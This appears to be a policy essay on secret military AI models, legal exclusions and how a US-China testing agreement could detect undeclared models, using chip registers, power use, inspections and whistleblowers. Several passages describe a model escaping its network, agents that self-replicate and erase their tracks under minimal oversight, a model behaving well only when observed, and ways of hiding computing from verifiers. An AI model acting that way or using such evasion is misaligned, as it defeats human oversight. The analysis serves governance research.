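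Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the military's use of such models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. When they failed to agree in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. It said it would keep control of its safety systems, run the models only in the cloud and not supply versions without guardrails.

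If OpenAI keeps to those terms, its classified models remain close to the public ones. The dispute also suggests that a supplier can limit military use only while the government lacks an alternative. Outsiders can learn little from it about what the models can do. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the US military had used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but the public does not know which version it used or for what, so it would be a guess to say that Claude planned the raid.

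Training on secret data seems to be the next step. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that, according to an official, the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified information. The report did not show that such a model existed. Fine-tuning on old intelligence reports might only teach a model the agencies' vocabulary, but fine-tuning on secret software flaws and successful intrusions could make it much better at cyberattacks than the version any public tester had seen.

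### The Chinese evidence

China's military does not publish product announcements as Anthropic does, so researchers rely on procurement notices, patents and academic papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that China's military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won many of them, but most of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts were firms and universities from outside the traditional defence industry. The military can therefore buy AI from private companies. However, a contract notice for "AI" may be for a camera that recognises ships rather than a frontier model.

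There is less evidence about language models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military units mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used a DeepSeek model. A tender shows only what a buyer wants, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products. In June 2025, an American official claimed that DeepSeek willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but the official did not publish the evidence.

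China's military may not need DeepSeek's help. The company publishes its weights, so a Chinese military engineer can copy a model onto a closed network and train away its refusals without leaving any trace at the company. An American engineer, or anyone else with enough computers, can do the same. It is reasonable to infer that somebody in China's military has done this, but no public document confirms a particular version.

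Fine-tuning is better documented. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a model called ChatBIT from one of Meta's early Llama models. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues to gather and process intelligence. That is a small amount of data by the field's standards, and Llama was already behind the frontier. The project shows how little a military needs to adapt a public model. However, the researchers described the work in an academic paper, so it was not secret, and nobody has shown that the army adopted it.

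Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly acknowledged training a frontier model. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear-weapons laboratories, to build a platform for training scientific models on federal data. China's military-run National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe supercomputers. Both states therefore have experienced engineers and large machines, but training a frontier model also takes enormous numbers of AI chips and people who know current methods. For now, AI companies have most of those chips and people. A secret state model as good as the best commercial ones is possible, but modified commercial models are cheaper and are a more likely explanation for most reports of "military AI".

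### What the law leaves out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act removes most military uses from the law's reach. The exclusion has three parts:

1. **National security.** The Act does not affect member states' own powers over national security, whatever kind of organisation does the work for them.
2. **Military systems.** It does not cover AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This applies to private contractors as well as armies, and whether or not anyone has modified the system.
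3. **Imported results.** It does not cover a system outside the European market if the EU uses only its output, and uses it exclusively for those purposes.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the developer sold Heron to European businesses and also to the French army, the Act would still apply to the commercial sales but not to the army's use. The Act would not cover a version made only for the army, but its recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) make clear that it would apply if the army passed its version to the police for ordinary law enforcement. The second and third parts of the exclusion refer to AI "systems", whereas the Act's duties on systemic risk apply to "models", so a lawyer could argue that those parts don't cover a general-purpose model supplied only to an army. The exclusion for national security would probably still exempt it.

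Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research, testing and development, including in civilian laboratories, before a system or model goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Under the EU's guidance, a company that intends to sell a model should manage serious risks throughout its development. But OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and a model like that would probably have fallen outside the Act even if a European laboratory had developed it.

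The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. It also lets states choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions. The article also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An intelligence agency's secret surveillance model would therefore remain subject to human-rights law, but the convention would not require the agency to let anyone test it.

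The US testing framework is unpublished, so its exclusions are harder to determine. But a voluntary framework for testing before release can miss Claude Gov or an internal research model even without a military exception, because neither has a public release to trigger testing. Among other federal rules, the White House budget office's 2025 instructions on how agencies should use AI explicitly exclude national security systems, which follow separate rules. Models outside the civilian rules may still be tested, since the armed forces test their own equipment and American evaluators can examine models in classified settings, but foreign testers have no right to see the results.

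California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes closer to covering internal use. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer might therefore have to report the risk of using Heron internally, but not the risk of a lawful federal operation that used it.

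China's 2023 rules cover only services for the public, so they do not require a security assessment from a company that supplies a model only to the army.

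## How secret military models would weaken a testing agreement

Civilian AI laws mostly leave military models out, and an agreement between the United States and China would probably do the same. A critic can turn that gap into an objection to joint testing as a whole:

1. States have strong reasons to keep their military models secret.
2. The secret models may be the most dangerous ones.
3. An agreement that misses them gives its members false assurance.
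4. Therefore joint testing fails.

The critic's conclusion needs a fourth premise, that joint testing is worthless unless it covers military models. But testing that exempts military models can still prevent harm from civilian ones.

### Why a state would hide a model

An attack on a browser loses most of its value once the target knows about it and installs a patch. An army that showed a rival what its model could do would therefore give up part of its advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens that state's security. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* notes that states may also conceal systems that perform badly, to protect their reputation.

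Governments and companies already keep some contracts secret. Fudan University, citing Reuters, describes a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful decisions. The full texts of Google's and OpenAI's classified agreements were not public in May 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. In November Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security at OpenAI, urged caution in any AI talks with China. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes her advice to weigh what information would come back.

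The best reply is that states sometimes want a rival to know what they have, because a weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists deterrence among the functions of statecraft that AI may strengthen or threaten. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models. But a government can reveal that it has such a model without revealing what the model can do, which testers need to know. The first premise therefore holds, at least for models that find and exploit software flaws.

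### Whether the secret models are the most dangerous

The US Army's plans are good evidence for the second premise. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to build agents that would find targets on an enemy's network, copy themselves onto nearby tablets and computers, and erase themselves before anyone noticed. According to the project's page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Experts warned that the agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool. The Army is asking contractors for agents that copy themselves and hide their tracks, behaviour that testers would treat as a serious failure in a commercial model.

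However, the most capable models come from companies. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American firms invested about $47 billion. Those figures are old, but American intelligence still appears to depend on commercial models. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper report, senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos. Officials also said that tests were under way to see whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. In this case, the secret is mainly how the government uses the model.

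Companies also have models that neither the public nor the government has seen. *Under the Radar*, from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, puts these models about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. This rough figure suggests that a state with a secret model would have to beat the companies' internal models, not just the ones on sale, to have the most capable model in the world.

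The danger also depends on who uses a model. A military model has a limited number of users acting under orders, while a public one may have millions, some of them criminals. The second premise is therefore plausible for espionage and sabotage by states, but doubtful for crime. The evidence is mixed for loss of control, because fewer people can misdirect a military model, but a specification like ECHOTRIBBLE's also removes much of the oversight that might catch a mistake.

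### Whether the agreement would mislead anyone

An agreement gives false assurance only if governments overestimate what it guarantees. Suppose Congress heard that every Chinese model had passed its tests, concluded that China could not attack American power stations, and cut spending on cyber defence. The agreement would then have made the United States less safe.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is prone to this kind of error. It claims that American officials are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiations, and that they keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. The institute is hostile to arms control, so its view is unsurprising. But if officials have behaved this way over missiles, they could do so over AI.

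The best reply is to state in the agreement that it does not cover secret military models. Baker treats testing frontier models, disclosing all of them, and limiting military ones as separate rules, so two states could adopt the first without claiming to have adopted the others. Their intelligence agencies would still assume that the other state had secrets. Rivals also do not need to trust each other to sign. A 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman finds that states sometimes hedge with lightly monitored agreements in periods of political uncertainty, while states that expect deception sign only with intensive verification. The third premise is therefore a warning about how politicians might describe an agreement, and clear wording would remove much of the danger.

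### One secret model, three goals

Suppose the United States and China test every public model by the same rules, but one of them also runs a secret military model that is six months ahead of the best public one. Whether joint testing has failed depends on what the two governments wanted from it.

If the agreement is meant to keep dangerous help from criminals and terrorists, most of its benefit survives. Criminals use models they can buy or download, and the testers have seen those. Kestrel doesn't help criminals as long as it stays on a closed network. Public models will reach Kestrel's level in about six months, but they will have to pass the tests when they do. Kestrel's owner could use those months to prepare harder tests, though it might not want to reveal how it knew they were needed.

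The agreement helps prevent loss of control only in the models it tests. Nobody outside Kestrel's government can check whether the model would break out of its network or attack a system its operators had told it to leave alone. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do this without ever being on sale. Testing public models may help a little if Kestrel is a modified version of one of them, because it may share faults that testers find in the original. But further training on secret data could add new faults or hide the old ones.

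Joint testing does not prevent military surprise. The tests show the rival only the minimum that Kestrel's owner can do, since any government can use its own country's public models. The rival could prepare for attacks at Heron's level and then face attacks at Kestrel's. A 30-day wait before releasing public models would widen the gap slightly, putting Kestrel about seven months ahead of them instead of six.

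### How the damage could spread

The benefit against criminals lasts only until Kestrel's weights are stolen or leaked. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Within a month, other attackers had built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Losing Kestrel's weights would be worse than losing a single tool, because whoever had them could keep producing new tools.

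The America First Policy Institute warns that a foreign state that stole an undisclosed model would gain stronger cyber and biological abilities than those of the models American agencies and companies use for defence. The same would apply to Kestrel. Developers often give selected defenders a strong new model before its public release so they can patch their systems, but few defenders outside Kestrel's own government would have had that chance. An escape could be as harmful as a theft, because the victims would not know what they were facing.

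A company could also avoid the tests by calling a product military. If Heron was likely to fail, the company could sell it to the armed forces as a defence system, keep using it to build the next model, and say that it had no plans to release it. The America First Policy Institute describes a civilian version of this trick, in which companies could escape the American framework by slightly altering a model or by arguing that they did not intend to release that particular version. It gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory whose work the government cannot see because it has never released a model.

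A company would have another reason to avoid government review besides the 30-day delay. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework would apparently restrict even a company's own staff from using a model during the review. That could slow down a laboratory that relied on the model for research. The leading laboratories also have the military customers they would need. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain about the military's ties to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

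Relabelling has limits because most of a laboratory's customers are civilians, and it cannot sell them a product reserved for the army. An agreement could reduce the incentive to relabel by exempting only a model's military use. The same weights would then still need a test before the company's staff or civilian customers used them. Relabelling is still probably the most likely of these problems, because it requires a contract and a cooperative defence ministry, whereas Kestrel would require a secret programme that no outsider discovered.

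If testers published a ranking of open-weight models by hacking ability, a rival's military engineers would also know which one to download and retrain. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence. Those researchers could choose the models from their reputation and public benchmarks, so military engineers may not need a ranking from testers. Details of how to get round Heron's safeguards would help them far more than its score, which is another reason to release only a verdict.

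Finally, the agreement could collapse even if Kestrel did not exist. A Chinese official who read the ECHOTRIBBLE documents might reasonably suspect that the United States had something better, and passing more tests could not prove him wrong. Real evidence would deepen the suspicion. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the discovery of one secret data centre would raise the question of how many others remained hidden. They suggest that the offender could regain some trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

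Suspicion does not always end an agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. Leaving also would not reveal Kestrel to a suspicious state, and it would end the tests that keep the rival's public models out of criminals' hands. A state has more reason to leave if the agreement holds back its own models while it believes the rival's are advancing quickly.

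### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how good detection would have to be. Suppose that the agreement requires each state to declare its military models, and that a state considers hiding one. If nobody finds out, it gains G compared with complying. If somebody does, it loses L compared with complying. With a chance of detection p, it can expect to gain

(1 − p) × G − p × L

A state expects to gain from cheating whenever p, its chance of being caught, is below G/(G + L), where G is its gain if it escapes detection and L is its loss if it is caught. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The state would then cheat even if it expected a 70% chance of being caught.

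| Gain if undetected, compared with the loss if caught | Chance of detection at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times as large | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for an attack on an alliance, and describes the set-up as deliberately simplified. The formula still shows why the penalty matters as much as the inspectors. If NIPP is right that Washington seldom acts on violations, L is small for anyone who cheats the United States, and the threshold rises towards 100%. If the agreement exempts military models altogether, running Kestrel would break no rule, so L would be zero and even certain detection would not deter it.

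Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals that agree to pause frontier development, where one may secretly continue. In his main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter it. These values are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the most important of them.

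At that level of monitoring, a state that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. The threat of detection can deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but it gives little protection against one that values the gain from cheating more highly or thinks it can avoid being caught. To reduce the success rate to 10%, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either would pay for in Gan's example. The most monitoring they would pay for gives about a 49% chance of detection at the start of the pause, well short of the 75% needed when the gain is three times the loss.

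Each side must also detect a secret advance early enough to respond. In Gan's example, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later, because its computing power has grown. By then, even the most monitoring either country would pay for would have only about a 27% chance of catching it in time, which is too low to deter it. The prospects are worse between equally capable countries. If both believed that a six-month lead would be decisive, no amount of monitoring they would pay for would deter a secret advance. Kestrel's lead is six months, though it is far from clear that such a lead would be decisive outside Gan's model.

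The risk of catastrophe can make cheating less attractive. Aarne and Petrie value cooperation at 1 and winning an AI race at 1.5, with a 10% chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone. Under these assumptions, a state should cheat only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, but raising the chance of disaster to one in three brings it back to about 75%. They treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, and admit that this is unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. A more realistic value for losing would make cheating more tempting in some cases.

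The simple formula also treats cheating as a single gamble, whereas Kestrel's owner would have to keep the secret year after year. If the chance of detection were 20% a year, it would be about 67% over five years. A state that is caught may also lose later agreements, which adds to the loss. CSIS notes research showing that repeated interaction makes agreements easier to enforce. But a state that expects a decisive advantage within a year may not care much about later agreements.

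A secret model may also harm its owner through faults that outside testers would have found. Suppose the gain from cheating is 3, the loss if caught is 1, and these faults add expected damage of 1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 50%, instead of 75% without the added damage. Such damage could occur. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares a model that behaves well only under observation to a logic bomb, malicious code that shows nothing unusual until a trigger arrives. But Kestrel's owner could still use its own best testers, so only the faults that they missed and foreign testers would have caught should count against cheating, and there may not be many of those.

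The formula also treats the state as a single person who knows the odds. In practice, an intelligence agency might hide a model from its own foreign ministry, or a government might cheat because it wrongly believed the other side was already cheating. Better detection would help in the second case because it could show that the other side was complying.

### Starting with civilian models

Trager and colleagues accept that military AI may be especially dangerous, but think governments should regulate civilian AI first. They argue that private companies build most of the leading models, that rules for companies appear feasible now, and that arms control tends to be slow and often fails. They want work on military rules to go on in parallel, without delaying the civilian ones.

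They also expect civilian rules to make military rules easier to establish later. Armed forces rely on civilian technology and suppliers, so a safety rule for companies can indirectly make military systems more reliable. Civilian standards can also be used to judge military models, and inspectors can learn on civilian models which methods work. The NSA's use of Mythos supports the first point, since the agency would probably benefit if a civilian test led Anthropic to correct a fault in the model. The last point is more speculative, because a method that works in a company's office may not work at a military base that refuses to admit inspectors.

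The main objection is that general-purpose models do not divide into civilian and military ones. Officials describe Mythos both as a tool for patching the Pentagon's systems and as a possible way to break into foreign networks. Trager and colleagues themselves define civilian AI in two ways. The first definition includes all AI except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as intelligence. The second depends on how people use the technology. Claude Gov would be civilian under the first definition, since Anthropic built it under its own authority, but military under the second.

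Other technologies pose the same difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to restrain a weapon also have to avoid limiting valuable civilian uses. States have nevertheless reached agreements on reactors, rockets and aircraft. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives two reasons for optimism about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its development would probably look different from most civilian AI work, and the economy would not yet depend on it. These reasons do not help with Heron, which is already useful to a software company and to an army.

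Testers could avoid some of the problem by examining the common model before anyone used it, and not examining what the army did with it afterwards. This would work for adapted commercial models, but it would not reveal what the army added to Kestrel with secret data. If a government trained Kestrel from scratch in its own data centre, there would be no common model to examine.

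## Finding or limiting undeclared models

Kestrel, the hypothetical secret military model, would be too small to find by searching for the model itself. With a trillion weights, it would take up about a terabyte, and an officer could carry it on a drive in a pocket. Its owner would have more trouble hiding the AI chips, electricity, engineers, data cables and strongly cooled building needed to make it, and someone involved might also tell outsiders about it.

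The owner could build a secret data centre, or use a known one and disguise the work as something ordinary. Baker's 2025 study for the research organisation RAND treats these as separate problems. Finding a hidden data centre requires searching a whole country, while finding hidden work in a known one requires a detailed account of what its chips were doing.

### How much computing a secret model takes

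Suppose that one chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and that it spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, since chips often have to wait for data. It draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 such chips would then take:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

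The site would draw 150 MW (100,000 × 1.5 kW), roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. Published estimates for 100,000 H100s are similar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 MW, or up to 200 MW for a cluster of denser, newer chips.

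Kestrel's owner could avoid most of this by adapting an existing model. If fine-tuning took 1% as many operations, 10,000 chips would finish in about two weeks and draw 15 MW, while 1,000 chips would take five months.

| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning, fast | Fine-tuning, slow | Running one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Time | 145 days | 14.5 days | 145 days | As long as needed |
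| Power | 150 MW | 15 MW | 1.5 MW | 24 kW |
| Electricity | 520 GWh | 5.2 GWh | 5.2 GWh | 0.6 MWh a day |

The last column assumes that each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can hold the model. Together, the servers would draw less power than one fast charger for electric cars. An army that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need far more servers.

The comparison depends on the 1% figure, which is an assumption. Teaching a model an intelligence agency's vocabulary might take much less. Putting Kestrel six months ahead of every public model might take 10% or more, in which case 10,000 chips would be busy for about five months.

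The adapter also needs weights to start from. A government can download an open-weight model or get a closed one from a domestic company. It could also steal one, although IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that the files' size makes them harder to copy out of a data centre unnoticed.

Training from scratch also needs more workers than fine-tuning. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, the 145-day run would have nearly 7,000 interruptions, or 47 a day, and the two-week fine-tuning job would have about 70 in total. Software can handle many interruptions automatically, but people have to replace dead chips and clean or reconnect optical cables.

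Secret training from scratch is therefore far easier to notice than secret adaptation of an existing model. The methods in Baker's study are for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Neither fine-tuning job fits, because the fast one is too short and the slow one uses too few chips.

### Counting chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting violations by the access each requires. A state can buy satellite images of another country without that country's permission, but it needs permission to inspect a building or attach a device to a computer there.

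With a chip register, manufacturers declare what they sell, owners declare what they buy, and auditors match the two lists. This is promising because few factories can make the most advanced chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a register in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. Declarations begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same number of chips as in the fast fine-tuning job. Within a year, the register covers every company with more than about 2,800. A company just below that threshold could still finish the fine-tuning in 52 days.

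In the scenario, auditors cannot trace about 1% of the computing power sold, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Analysts later find half of it in satellite images, and the two governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. The scenario's figures are guesses about a deal that does not exist.

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, has also estimated how much computing power China could hide. According to a passage that a reader quotes under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete the 5 × 10^26 run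 in less than ten days.

Hiding 1% of the world's chips would hide a lot of them if there are hundreds of millions. But running 1.5 million H100s would draw more than 2,000 MW. Newer chips would need less power, but running them would still give investigators another chance to find them. The estimate covers only the diversion of the chips, not what investigators might discover afterwards. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

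Today's records are much worse than the scenario's. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that American rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but finds gaps in enforcement, especially with middlemen. A register would also need access to China's own chip factories, and it would miss any earlier sales that nobody recorded. Future chips might prove their location by exchanging signed messages with known computers, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

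### Buildings and electricity

Analysts who cannot track the chips can look for the data centres that house them. A 150 MW data centre takes months to build and needs large transformers and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph much of this, and the grid operator would notice the demand for electricity. A 15 MW site stands out less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and many factories use that much electricity too.

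A state could keep a large site off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military already knows how to generate that much electricity without a public power station. It also says that the amount of computing chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the 150 MW run would need only about 37 MW after three years. Frontier models may need more computing by then, which would offset some of the saving.

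Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, and found that power and cooling would be manageable. The heat would be hard to see from space. They estimate how much the water would warm by dividing the waste heat by the product of the water's heat capacity, the speed of the current, and the width and depth of the water that carries the heat away. For 200 MW of waste heat carried by water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the warming to about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In calm fresh water the rise could be between 0.7°C and 2.4°C, so a data centre in a lake would be harder to hide.

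Listening is a little more promising. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating sensor would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, usually inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies.

Construction would be easier to notice. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Satellites can follow these ships even if their crews switch off the tracking signals, and repairs would bring ships back repeatedly. The researchers conclude that a state would find it easier to disguise the data centre as an ordinary industrial building on land, where equipment arrives in ordinary lorries and technicians can come to work without attracting attention. Satellites are therefore most useful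 before a site opens, and they may miss one that a state finished before the agreement took effect.

### Inspections and recording devices

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips but cannot tell what they are computing. Baker describes three technical ways to find out. Chips could keep their own protected logs. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips. Or sensors such as power meters could estimate how much work the site did, while trusted computers reran samples of the declared jobs. If the declared jobs did not account for all the estimated work, the owner would have to explain the rest.

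The accounts would have to be very accurate to expose a small job. Fine-tuning Kestrel on 10,000 chips for two weeks would use only 0.4% of the yearly capacity of a 100,000-chip site, so even investigators who could measure the year's work to within 1% might miss it. Daily checks would be more likely to catch it, because the job would take up a tenth of the site while it ran. The owner could respond by running the job more slowly on 1,000 chips, which would use 1% of the site each day.

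*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between the building and the outside world to record a fingerprint of the data passing through. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the owner to send the matching data to a checking facility that protects the secrets in it. A gateway device would remove signals hidden in the traffic, for instance in the timing of messages. This could stop an owner from sending Kestrel's weights or answers out through the cables, but it would not stop someone from carrying out a drive or analysts from using Kestrel inside the building.

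The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This is compatible with Baker's view that the research is unfinished, since Baker describes what states could rely on without such an effort. IFP, an American think tank, wants such an effort, with a consortium to build test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre.

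Military secrecy would remain a problem even if the devices worked. The Oxford report says that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles. If an army refused to let inspectors into a data centre that the agreement covered, the other side could treat the refusal as a violation. Baker notes that this has happened in nuclear non-proliferation. But if the agreement exempted military sites, refusing entry to one would not indicate a violation.

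A military exemption would also make the agreement easier to verify. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that states especially need checks that can withstand deliberate cheating if the rules have no military exemption and a secret violation could bring a strategic advantage. Two governments concerned mainly about criminals misusing AI could accept weaker checks.

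### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence gathering, staff interviews and rewards for whistleblowers need no new technology. Baker considers them the quickest methods to put in place but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An interviewer may notice that two engineers describe the same project differently. But a whistleblower may face prison for treason, and few people would trust a foreign government's promise to protect them.

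The chance of a leak depends heavily on the size of the team. If each insider had a 0.1% chance of revealing the project in a given year, a team of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of at least one leak that year, and a team of 50 about a 5% chance. A frontier training run might involve 1,000 people, including builders, suppliers and repair crews, while fine-tuning could involve 50.

Armies also leave procurement records. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They show it buying advanced American chips, as well as models trained on such chips or distilled from American models. This is useful evidence about ordinary purchases, but an army that wanted to hide Kestrel would not publish procurement documents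 for it. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

Combining several weak methods can raise the chance of detection. If four independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. That is just above the 75% at which cheating is no longer worthwhile for a state that would gain three times as much as it stands to lose. For a small adaptation, each method might have only a 5% chance, and the total would be about 19%. These chances are invented, and the real methods are not fully independent, because a convincing factory building can fool analysts of both satellite pictures and the power grid.

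### How two earlier programmes came to light

States have hidden much larger projects than Kestrel from treaty partners. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while it was expanding a secret weapons programme. The convention, which took effect in 1975, provided for no inspections. Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed medicines and vaccines, did much of the weapons work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Their main recourse under the convention was to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

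The scale of the programme became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year. Russia then agreed to further visits, but it never opened its main military biological laboratories to the Americans and the British.

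Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the country's declared nuclear material, much of it at the Tuwaitha complex near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites that Iraq had not declared. The inspectors did their job correctly, but it was to confirm that no declared material was missing.

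After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. In June, the inspectors followed up intelligence reports at a military base near Falluja. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed lorries driving away with parts of enrichment machines. Over the next months, inspections and captured documents exposed a large programme to build a nuclear bomb.

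The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including research and the manufacture of important equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples from the surroundings to look for traces of nuclear material. The United States accepted a version that lets it exclude activities of direct national-security significance. A military exemption in an AI agreement would therefore have a precedent, though the protocol was meant mainly for states without nuclear weapons.

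The Iraqi case is a strong argument against an AI agreement that lets inspectors see only declared data centres. It also suggests that a weak system can be worth starting with, because the agency already had inspectors and experience to build on in 1991. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

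Slow detection is a bigger problem for AI. The Soviet programme violated the convention for about 14 years before Pasechnik defected, and Iraq's enrichment work went on for most of a decade. If it took even two years to find Kestrel, public models would have passed it long before then. Biological and nuclear work also leaves physical traces, such as spores or uranium particles. Training a model leaves nothing similar in the air or soil, although an attack by the model might leave code that investigators could study.

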